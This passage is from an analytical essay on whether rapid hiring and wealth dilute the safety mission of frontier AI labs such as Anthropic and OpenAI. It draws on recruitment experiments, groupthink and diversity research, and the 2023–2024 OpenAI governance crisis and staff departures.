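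Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI on policy and the company's readiness for AGI until October 2024, has made a stronger criticism. He thinks OpenAI has hired many people who know little about its mission. He knew the company well when it was small, but he left before many of its current employees arrived, so he can know most of them only secondhand. People can also know little about the mission without being indifferent to it, since someone who has never read the Charter might agree with every line. Still, if Brundage is right, OpenAI's recruiters have been less selective about belief in the mission than they claim.

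### Who took Meta's money

In the summer of 2025, Meta's unusually large pay offers tested many researchers' motives. Altman claimed in June that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people received offers on that scale. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, publicly denied that they had received such bonuses.

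Some offers were even larger. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta, then accepted when the company doubled its offer. According to The Wall Street Journal, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, refused a Meta package that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch joined Meta in October anyway, so his refusal in the summer would have been poor evidence of his loyalties. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight left OpenAI for Meta and returned within about a month, which suggests that they cared about more than money.

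Anthropic reportedly lost two engineers to Meta, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin. Both had worked at Meta before, so they may have had reasons besides pay to go. According to TechRepublic, Amodei said that some of those who refused Meta's offers "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted one. Both men had an interest in describing the people who stayed as the better ones.

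Amodei declined to match the offers because he thought it would be unfair. He argued that you shouldn't be "paid ten times more than the guy next to you" who is just as skilled, only because Zuckerberg happened to pick you. A source told Axios that Anthropic doesn't negotiate with new recruits either. This probably reduces resentment, and it keeps pay from depending on bargaining skill. But it also means the company never sees how hard a candidate would push for money, which might reveal more than their answer to the question about worthless shares.

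OpenAI, by contrast, was giving special awards, some worth millions of dollars, to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, payable over two years, The Verge reported in August 2025. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. In December, OpenAI dropped a rule that made new employees wait six months for their first shares. Dropping the rule means a disappointed newcomer gives up less money by leaving early, and it makes the company more attractive to people who never planned to stay.

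Refusing Meta's offers was extremely profitable for people with a lot of Anthropic stock. A holding worth $5 million at the early 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion would have been worth about $120 million at the listing valuation of about $1.5 trillion, before dilution from newly issued shares. The refusals no longer look like sacrifices, and future candidates could easily conclude that loyalty is financially rewarding.

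### What the November 2026 listing changed

Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares long before the listing. In May 2025 the company offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported plans for another sale in February, which Gülen (2026) put at $5 billion to $6 billion. Some early employees were therefore already wealthy when trading began on 19 November, and had kept working.

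The listing gave staff a public market for their shares but limited how much they could sell at first. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), a lock-up agreement stops most existing shareholders from selling for up to 180 days, and co-founders and holders of more than 0.5% of the company for up to 365. But employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

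According to the Barron's article, each of the seven founders planned to sell $250 million of shares in the offering itself (3,378,378 shares at an assumed price of $74). They seem to have done so, because Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic issued about 956 million of the 980 million shares sold. Existing holders therefore sold about 24 million, almost exactly the total the founders had planned to sell. At the final price of $83, each founder would have received about $280 million before costs.

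The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A day later they closed at $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). An employee with 10,000 shares who sold the permitted 1,000 at the first day's closing price would have received about $97,000 before tax. Her remaining 9,000 shares would have lost about $73,000 in value by the next day's close.

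Since the listing, staff can follow the share price every day. An engineer who argued for delaying a model used to have to guess how the delay would affect the value of her shares, but now she and her colleagues can see the market's reaction within hours. Under securities law, an employee who knows that an important model has failed a safety test may also have to wait until the news is public before selling shares.

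It is too early to know whether people will leave. Anthropic's shares have traded for only two days, and most cannot be sold until about mid-May 2027 unless the company allows earlier sales. The founders and largest holders may have to wait until November. Employees who want to resign and sell have good reason to stay at least until their own restrictions end, so low attrition this winter would be weak evidence of commitment to the mission.

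### Votes for people who give shares away

Anthropic has also created a class of shares that could protect the influence of committed staff. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class E stock, which goes to employees other than the co-founders, carries votes on limited matters and gives no right to profits. The blogger thezvi, in a close reading of the filing, concludes that employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. He also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that normally chooses most of the board.

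If he is right, newcomers dilute these votes much less than they dilute the workforce. Suppose an early employee holds 200,000 shares and pledges half, while each of 50 newcomers holds 5,000 and pledges a tenth. The early employee's 100,000 pledged shares would carry four times as many votes as the 25,000 pledged by all 50 newcomers. A stock pledge is also harder to fake than enthusiasm in an interview, because it costs the employee something.

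But it is an imperfect measure of commitment. A recent hire who pledged everything she had would get 5,000 votes, a twentieth as many as the early employee who kept 100,000 shares for himself. People also pledge for tax reasons, because their colleagues do, or because Anthropic matches donations. Someone who cares about AI safety but has debts or a sick parent may be unable to pledge anything.

The employees' votes also depend on the founders staying. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their voting company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special shares of both founders and employees are cancelled without payment. Staff would therefore lose this power after most of the people who shaped the mission had gone, and the trust would have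 much more control.

### Does higher pay attract less committed people?

To test whether high pay attracts people who care less about a cause, economists have recruited for real public-service jobs and randomly varied what the adverts promised. Three of the best-known experiments led to different conclusions.

In a study published in 2013, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi examined a Mexican government programme that was hiring community development agents in 2011. Some recruitment sites advertised 5,000 pesos a month and others 3,750. Applicants took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation. The higher salary attracted people who were more able and, by these measures, at least as inclined towards public service. It also made people more likely to accept an offer.

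Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues worked with the Zambian government on recruiting health workers in 48 districts, and published the final results in 2020. The adverts emphasised opportunities for promotion in half the districts and serving the community in the other half. The job and the pay were the same everywhere. The career adverts attracted applicants who were, on average, less motivated to help others. But the most talented of the extra applicants were as motivated to help others as anyone else, and the selection panels tended to hire them. Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25% compared with the other districts.

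Erika Deserranno (2019) found nearly the opposite in Uganda. BRAC, a large charity, was recruiting village health promoters, who would earn money by selling health products. Deserranno varied the earnings that recruiters told people to expect. Higher figures attracted more applicants but discouraged people with strong prosocial motives, because applicants took higher pay as a sign that the job did less good for the community. The more prosocial recruits stayed longer and performed better.

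| Experiment | What varied | Who applied | What happened on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Salary: 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month | More able people, at least as motivated | Not part of the comparison |
| Zambia | Emphasis on promotion or on service | Less prosocial people on average, with talented exceptions | Career recruits did better |
| Uganda | Earnings that applicants were told to expect | More people, but fewer with strong prosocial motives | Prosocial recruits did better and stayed longer |

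These results conflict less than they appear to. The Zambian experiment did not vary pay, and people may see promotion as a chance to do more good as well as earn more. In Uganda the job was new, so people used the promised earnings to work out what kind of job it was. The applicants in Mexico wanted a salaried government post, and they may have learned little from a higher salary about whether the work was worthwhile. They also answered the questions about motivation as part of the selection process, so some may have exaggerated their public spirit.

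Selection also explains part of the difference. In Zambia, the career adverts made the average applicant less prosocial but not the average recruit, because the panels could choose whom to hire. A lab with thousands of applicants is in a similar position if its interviewers can recognise commitment, which is doubtful. The invented example in an earlier section assumed that a pay rise attracted only uncommitted people and left the number of committed applicants unchanged. That looks too pessimistic given the Mexican results but too optimistic given the Ugandan ones, because some committed people might stop applying.

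None of these findings transfers easily to frontier labs. The higher salary in Mexico was a third more than the lower one, whereas Meta's second offer to Deitke was double its first, which was already enormous. The Ugandan finding is probably least relevant to Anthropic, since most applicants already know a good deal about the company. It may apply to a new group with no reputation, because a researcher who hears that an unfamiliar team will pay $100 million might reasonably wonder what is wrong with the work.

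The experiments also leave out people who become rich after they join, as many lab employees have. Someone who joined in 2022 because she believed in the mission may now think a good deal about the stock price. Her new wealth could make her more cautious about damaging the company, or it could let her speak her mind because she no longer needs the job.

### Start-ups that hired for cultural fit

The closest precedent for the labs comes from Silicon Valley in the 1990s, where James Baron and Michael Hannan of Stanford followed nearly 200 young technology firms. *Organizational Blueprints for Success in High-Tech Start-Ups* (2002) summarises their results. They asked founders what they had expected to attach people to the firm, how they chose staff and how they controlled the work. Founders who used the "commitment" model wanted employees to feel a strong bond with the company, hired them for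 cultural fit and relied on colleagues to enforce standards among themselves. Founders who used the "star" model recruited people with exceptional long-term potential, gave them challenging work and trusted them to do it without close supervision.

None of the firms that began with the commitment model failed during the study, and they were quick to go public. After listing, however, firms that began with the star model grew faster in value. Baron and Hannan classed only about one firm in seven as a pure commitment firm, so the survival record covers perhaps two dozen companies. With a sample that small, a true failure rate of about 12% would still produce no failures roughly one time in twenty.

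In a related 2001 paper, *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Diane Burton found that firms that changed their employment model lost more staff, and that these departures hurt later performance. The longest-serving employees were especially likely to leave. This makes sense, because they had joined under the old arrangement and had the most reason to feel that the firm had broken it.

A lab can hire thousands of people without changing its model in this sense. Anthropic has kept its culture interview, its fixed offers and all seven founders, so Baron and Hannan's results give less reason to worry about it than its growth rate alone might suggest. Google DeepMind's shift from research towards products fits the warning better. But a commitment firm's culture can be built around almost anything, including friendship or loyalty to the boss, and a company can survive while its purpose changes. OpenAI's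 mission statement, for example, used to mention safety and no longer does, and the company has since become hugely valuable.

### New employees or the people in charge?

Founders and directors made changes that are easy to blame on newcomers, such as shortening OpenAI's mission statement and restructuring the company. They also made the changes in safety policy described in a later section.

The Anthropic founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so five thousand employees who joined for the money could not outvote them. The trust elects four of the seven directors. According to Barron's, a founder keeps a say in how the Class F vote is cast after selling or giving away up to 98% of the shares held at the listing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's explanation that the founders are "distinctly equipped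 to be stewards of our mission".

This protects the mission only as long as the founders still hold to it. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". The blogger thezvi, however, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, and that its business would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research. The two positions are compatible if the promise concerns particular models and the filing concerns the overall race, but they could conflict in a close case.

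The company's spending plans may influence that case more than the beliefs of new staff do. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments for computing and other purchases at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Investors also want growth, and Dina (2026) noted in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% to 47%. In the short term, though, the listing makes it easier for the company to be cautious. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and, according to Zinner, expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and an accompanying private sale. Together these would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over.

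New employees can still weaken the mission indirectly. Founders depend on staff to tell them when a test looks wrong, and they have reason to fear losing people who would resign over a broken promise. If 80% of engineers would seriously consider leaving after a reckless release, the founders have to take that into account, but they have more freedom if only 20% would. Dilution therefore matters most when leaders are themselves tempted to abandon the mission.

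### What newcomers bring

Growth also brings in people from outside the small circle of early believers. Early Anthropic drew heavily on the AI safety community, where many people could discuss how a superintelligent system might deceive its makers, but probably far fewer had defended a large company against foreign spies. Anthropic now needs people with each kind of experience. Lena, the hypothetical security engineer who always takes the best-paid job, might do more to keep a dangerous model from being stolen than an idealist who is still learning security.

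The Zambian results partly support this view, since ambitious recruits served their communities better than recruits who had responded to an appeal to service. The comparison works best for jobs where managers can see the results. A hospital can count visits and weigh children, and a lab can check whether Lena's defences survive an attack. Managers have a harder time checking whether a researcher looked hard enough for a flaw that would delay a launch, so her motives matter more in that work.

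Outsiders can also correct mistaken beliefs about the mission. A former hospital manager may notice that a plan for using AI in medicine ignores how doctors work, and an economist who doubts that AGI is near may ask for evidence that her colleagues stopped asking for years ago. The economist may help the lab pursue its founding purpose more sensibly than another believer would, even though hiring her counts as mission dilution because she did not join for that purpose.

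Anthropic may not need to keep hiring as fast as it has recently. Its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Barron's, and the company says Claude wrote 90% of contributions to its code in September. If AI takes over more of the work, the company could keep expanding with a fairly stable workforce. That would slow the dilution of its founding mission, but it would also leave fewer openings for people with different views.

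## Do like-minded groups make worse decisions?

People who already agree tend to make the same mistakes, and discussion tends to make their views more extreme. It is less certain that they make worse decisions overall. The sceptical economist from the previous section might ask useful questions, but she could also draw a lab into months of unnecessary argument.

The best-known theory on the subject is groupthink, psychologist Irving Janis's term for poor group decisions that result from the wish to agree. Janis developed it in the early 1970s by comparing American foreign-policy disasters with successes. The disasters included the failure to prepare for Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The successes were the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Europe after the Second World War, and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

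Janis thought that certain conditions make a group too eager to agree. In his model, this eagerness produces recognisable symptoms, which lead to faulty procedures and usually to a bad outcome. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) summarises the whole model before criticising it. The table follows that summary and adds an invented example for each stage.

| Stage | What Janis listed | How it might look at a lab |
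|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | A close-knit group | The launch committee has worked together for years |
| Faults in the organisation | Insulation from outsiders; a leader who pushes one answer; no methodical procedure; members with similar backgrounds and ideology | The chief executive opens the meeting by saying he hopes to release on Thursday |
| Pressure from the situation | An outside threat, with little hope of a better answer than the leader's; low self-esteem after failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma | A rival is about to release a stronger model |
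| Symptoms | Illusions of invulnerability and unanimity; belief in the group's own morality; explaining away warnings; stereotypes of opponents; self-censorship; pressure on dissenters; members who shield the group from bad news | An engineer keeps quiet about an odd test result because everyone else seems satisfied |
| Faulty procedures | Considering too few options and goals; no second look at chosen or rejected options; a poor or biased search for information; no contingency plan | Nobody works out how to withdraw the model if something goes wrong |

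Mission screening is more likely to create similar ideology than any other condition that Janis linked to groupthink. Janis added similar ideology to his list only after studying the Watergate cover-up, according to Esser's 1998 review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*.

### Does groupthink exist?

Groupthink theory as a whole has done badly in tests. Aldag and Fuller found "little support for the full groupthink model". No study had tested the whole theory, and none had produced results fully consistent with it. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies over that period, none of which supported the full chain from conditions to symptoms to faulty procedures.

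Much of the early support for groupthink came from studies of famous disasters. A researcher who knows that a decision ended badly can easily find ignored warnings, and may never look for them in decisions that ended well. Esser and a colleague, for example, coded 88 statements from the official report on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle accident. They found twice as many statements pointing towards groupthink as away from it, but had no successful launch for comparison.

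Janis considered cohesion the most important condition for groupthink, but it predicts very little about how well groups decide. In a 1985 experiment, Carrie Leana asked teams of students to recommend the order in which a company should lay off six employees. Contrary to Janis's theory, members of less cohesive teams withheld more information than members of cohesive ones. Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Their data did suggest that cohesion might do harm in large groups when it comes from personal liking rather than commitment to the task. If that is right, a lab takes a greater risk by hiring people its interviewers like than by hiring people committed to its mission.

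The leader's behaviour matters more. Esser reports fairly consistent evidence that teams share fewer facts and consider fewer solutions when the leader promotes a preferred solution. In Leana's experiment, teams tended to accept a solution that a directive leader had announced early, although members privately agreed with it less. Aldag and Fuller were unimpressed by such findings, because a leader who discourages discussion will almost by definition get less of it.

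There is hardly any evidence on whether similar beliefs cause groupthink. In 1989 Clark McCauley reanalysed eight decisions from the crises that Janis had studied. He found that the best predictors of groupthink were insulation, a leader who promoted one answer, and similarity among members. But one of the eight was Watergate, the case that had given Janis the idea that similar ideology contributes to groupthink, so the test was partly circular. When Esser analysed the Challenger launch in 1995, he found every condition on Janis's list except similarity. None of the laboratory studies in Esser's review had varied how similar members' ideologies were.

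Methodical procedures seem to protect a group even when most of Janis's conditions are present. Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead studied the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. The jury met five of the conditions but showed none of the symptoms. They thought this was mainly because it worked through the evidence methodically. The last step in Janis's theory, from faulty procedures to bad outcomes, also has some support. In a study of 19 international crises, Janis and two colleagues found that American presidents got worse outcomes when they and their advisers followed more of the faulty procedures.

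Reviewers disagree about how much of groupthink theory to keep. Esser thought it was too early to accept or reject it. Most experimenters had given students a hypothetical problem, which is a poor imitation of a cabinet in a crisis, so their failure to produce the full pattern is not conclusive. Aldag, writing after the Covid pandemic, was more critical, comparing groupthink to the chupacabras, a legendary monster that people blame for everything from dead livestock to failed crops.

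### Talking to people who agree

Researchers have better evidence that discussion makes like-minded people more extreme, an effect called group polarisation. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 people in Colorado met in groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups were from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more, even when they gave their opinions anonymously.

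One explanation is that a group leaning one way produces mostly arguments for that side, and each member hears some of them for the first time. Another is that people want to appear at least as committed as the rest of the group. People also become more confident when others agree with them, even if they all got the idea from the same article.

Suppose six engineers each think a new model is probably safe to release, and each has a different reason. After a discussion, every engineer has heard five new arguments for release and perhaps one against. All six become more confident, although nobody has run another test.

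The engineers may still be right. If the six reasons are good and independent, they should be more confident after hearing them. The Boulder groups' growing concern about global warming may also have brought them closer to the truth. The Colorado experiment compared two kinds of like-minded group, so it can't show whether mixed groups would have reached better conclusions.

### When errors cancel out

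Group forecasts are easier to analyse, because some of their behaviour follows from arithmetic. If a crowd's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, then:

crowd's squared error = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

The variance is the average squared difference between each estimate and the crowd's. The equation is always true because each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the crowd's, plus the crowd's error. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms disappear because differences from an average add up to zero.

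In the table, three crowds of three people forecast how many months AI will take to master some task. The true answer is 40.

| Estimates | Crowd's estimate | Members' average squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 60, 65 | 60 | 417 | 17 | 400 |
| 10, 50, 90 | 50 | 1,167 | 1,067 | 100 |
| 20, 60, 100 | 60 | 1,467 | 1,067 | 400 |

Members of the second crowd are, on average, much worse forecasters than members of the first. But one of them forecasts far too low and the others too high, so much of their error cancels out, whereas everyone in the first crowd forecasts too high. The third crowd disagrees exactly as much as the second but does no better than the first. Disagreement therefore helps only when it offsets the rest of the group's error. A lab that hired someone with an absurd forecast for the sake of variety could easily make its average forecast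 worse.

Shared errors also limit the value of numbers. Suppose 100 people make estimates that are right on average and equally variable, but the errors of any two people correlate at 0.3, perhaps because they read the same essays. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of about 3.3 people whose errors are independent:

100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 3.3

Hiring another 900 people like them would barely help, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.33. Reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the figure for the original 100 people to 9.2. For forecasting, a lab would therefore gain more from a few people who formed their opinions differently than from hundreds of new employees who share the staff's existing views.

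The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody outside the labs knows how strongly their employees' errors correlate. The formula also applies only to averages, whereas a lab may need just one person to notice a dangerous flaw in a model, provided that her colleagues listen.

### Does a mix of views improve the work?

Politically mixed teams of Wikipedia editors tended to produce better articles, according to *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017). The study inferred editors' politics from how much they had written in articles about American conservatism and liberalism, and used a computer program to rate each article's quality from its content. The final version covered 232,000 pages, according to UChicago News' *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*. The link between political mix and quality was strongest for articles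 about politics, but it also appeared for social issues and science.

The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. For political articles, a one-unit increase in a team's political variance multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 19. But one unit is the difference between a team with uniform politics and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. Based on the study's figures, a difference of that size would raise the odds by about 12% for political articles and by 2–3% for the other two subjects.

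Shi and colleagues also examined the "talk pages" where editors argue over changes. The most mixed teams discussed a slightly narrower range of topics than the least mixed teams, but in more varied language. They argued at greater length and with less hostility, and they cited Wikipedia's policies more often, such as the one requiring a neutral point of view.

Articles that were already good may have attracted a wider range of editors. Editors also choose what to work on, so people who can't stand their political opponents may have stayed away. Those who took part had rules for settling arguments and usually no deadline. A lab a week from a launch has less time to argue, and its staff may have no agreed rule for deciding who is right.

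Lu Hong and Scott Page used a mathematical model in 2004 to make a more general case for diversity. In the model, people look for the best solution to a problem by different methods, and each eventually gets stuck. Someone with another method may then improve on the best solution so far. The best individual performers may use such similar methods that they all get stuck in the same place, in which case a more varied group of weaker performers can beat them.

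The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem assumed most of what it claimed to prove. One of its assumptions is that someone available can improve on any solution short of the best, so a large enough varied group is bound to succeed. The group of top performers is in effect made up of copies of one person who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson also argued that the accompanying computer simulation showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity.

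The model also assumes that everyone can recognise a better solution when they see it, which may not always hold in a lab. Engineers trying to make a program run faster can do this, because they can time it. But people deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release may disagree about what "safe enough" means, and a colleague's new idea may then just give them something else to disagree about.

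### The costs of disagreement

Studies of ordinary work teams suggest smaller benefits. Sujin Horwitz and Irwin Horwitz combined many such studies in 2007 and found that teams with more varied job-related knowledge did slightly better on average, while variety in traits such as age, sex and ethnicity made no clear difference. In 2010 Günter Stahl and colleagues found that culturally mixed teams tended to be more creative but had more conflict and felt less united. Most of this research measured people's jobs or backgrounds, which are a poor guide to their opinions about AI.

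Varied groups can also be slow. In a 1996 study of American airlines, Donald Hambrick, Theresa Cho and Ming-Jer Chen found that companies with more varied top managers made bolder moves and performed better overall, though they took longer to act and to respond to competitors. A frontier lab might value speed more than an airline does if its leaders think a three-month delay would let a careless rival take the lead. But a slower decision may be better if the model they are about to release is dangerous.

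### Is AI safety an intellectual monoculture?

Several critics have argued that people who work on AI safety think too much alike. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community develops and spreads its ideas, looking at careers advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They found that close-knit networks and shared jargon gave the community influence but also created a risk of monoculture, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field. They also noted how heavily its members rely on trust and reputation, which saves time when the trusted person is right but also lets that person's mistakes spread quickly.

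Some of the criticism is about which problems count as safety problems. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, objected that the idea of safety at Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit left out harms that AI had already done, such as mistranslations that had led officials to refuse people asylum. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the people and institutions around an AI system as well as the system itself.

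In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start by defining AI safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that people in the field often talk as if it were mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a related point about AI research as a whole, which English-speaking White and Asian men dominate. It cites researchers who think such a community is likely to neglect problems in India and other non-Western places.

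Others think a wider definition of AI safety would make things worse. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, said that treating the survival of civilisation and the diversity of AI-generated pictures as one subject was a "purposeful confusion of terms". He was being polemical, but specialisation does have advantages. A cancer institute that ignores heart disease isn't suffering from groupthink. The comparison works less well for a frontier lab, which sells its models to the public and is responsible for everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones.

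Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, and that in escaping academia's drawbacks they may have lost some of its strengths. One such strength is presumably that professors must convince reviewers who do not share their assumptions.

These critics explain how a close community could come to share a mistake, but none of them measured whether it makes worse decisions than a more varied group. No controlled study of decision-making inside a frontier lab appears to be public. Applying this research to the labs therefore means arguing by analogy from studies of students, juries, Wikipedia editors and presidents' advisers.

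### Which decisions at a lab depend on shared assumptions?

A belief about when AGI will arrive can affect many decisions at once. If nearly everyone at a lab expects it within three years, managers will tend to cancel research that needs six. If AGI takes fifteen years instead, the lab will have given up useful safety work across many teams for the same reason. A few people with longer timelines could keep some of that work going as insurance. As in the forecasting example, they would be useful even if their estimates were no better than anyone else's, as long as they erred in the other direction.

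Decisions about racing, like Anthropic's founding bet, rest on the assumption that rivals will build powerful AI anyway and would be less careful with it. People who reject the bet will seldom apply to work at the company, so a meeting about whether to slow down may include nobody who thinks the company should never have entered the race. Janis described groups that face an outside threat and see little hope of a better answer than their leader's. That description fits a lab in a race rather well, though his theory may be shaky.

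Hopeful groups can also make bad decisions. Paul 't Hart described groups that ignore risks because they see a chance of great success, and he thought the Reagan administration's Iran–Contra affair was an example. According to Esser, 't Hart and his colleagues argued that making members personally accountable helps frightened groups think more carefully but shouldn't help overoptimistic ones. A lab could be afraid of its rivals and excited about curing diseases at the same time.

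Different views probably help most, and cause the least conflict, when a team is choosing what to test. A testing team whose members all worry mainly about models deceiving their makers may write excellent tests for deception but never check whether the model gives worse medical advice in Hindi than in English. A nurse from Delhi might think of that. She could add her test without persuading anyone to drop theirs, whereas someone who wants to delay a launch has to persuade the others.

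Some work goes better when people already agree. If an intruder is copying a model, Lena, the hypothetical security engineer, needs colleagues who have already agreed on which systems to shut down. The Google DeepMind safety team's claim about easier coordination is most convincing for urgent work like this, where the goal is obvious and delay is harmful.

Agreement about procedures can also make it easier to disagree about facts. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, warns against the idea that managers can install a safety culture like an operating system. It describes such a culture as a frame that allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety requires it. The two pilots can disagree completely about the weather, provided they agreed before take-off that either may call off the landing.

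## What happens when lab staff disagree with the company?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who think an organisation is getting worse can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Loyal members put off leaving and try to change things first. Managers have more reason to listen to members they think might eventually leave.

Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics. He also thought that people who had worked hard to get into an organisation might be slow to notice its decline, since that would mean admitting they had wasted the effort. Once they did notice, he expected them to complain harder than others. Both ideas could apply to a lab whose staff got in through several rounds of interviews, including one about their values.

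### OpenAI's staff against its board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, employees sent the directors a letter demanding that they reinstate him and resign. The signers warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Less than five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The signers lost nothing by protesting and threatening to leave together.

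Shared mission is one explanation for the near-unanimity. The signers complained that the directors had said destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission", so both sides claimed to be defending the same mission. Employees also had a financial motive, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. There was also social pressure. An unnamed employee told Business Insider that senior colleagues had phoned people late at night and urged them to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that staff had been afraid of retaliation from Altman. She was not a neutral witness, but she had talked to some of them.

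A nearly unanimous letter is weak evidence of what people privately think. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978 with a model. Suppose one person in a group of 100 will sign regardless, a second will sign once one other person has, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 end up signing. If the second person instead waits for two signatures, the letter stops at one signature, even though the two groups have almost identical opinions.

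OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations better than outsiders can. If money mattered most, employees with shares to sell should have signed sooner than recent hires who had none. If pressure mattered most, signatures should have come in bursts after the phone calls, and a secret ballot would have produced a smaller majority.

The public evidence shows only that people could sign the letter demanding Altman's return without having much confidence in him. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it after voting to remove Altman. Jan Leike, who ran a safety team with Sutskever, publicly called on the board to resign. Both men left OpenAI six months later.

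### The departures of 2024

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Their team worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He moved to Anthropic, and OpenAI broke up the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, told Fortune in August that the number of people at OpenAI working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Each departure left the remaining critics with fewer allies, which is the pattern Hirschman feared.

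Kokotajlo's own departure had a greater effect. Vox reported in May that OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. They were also forbidden to disclose that the promise existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not take back their shares and released most of them from the promise.

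Until then, the silence of OpenAI's former employees had been poor evidence that they were content. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms and said the company would not enforce them.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who speak out about safety, to support an anonymous system for alerting regulators and the public, and to allow a "culture of open criticism" as long as trade secrets were protected, according to the New York Post (2024). The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI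 withheld their names, while Neel Nanda, a current Google DeepMind researcher, signed openly. This suggests that OpenAI staff were more afraid than Google DeepMind staff, though so few people signed that it proves little.

### Jacob Coxon and the resignations of 2026

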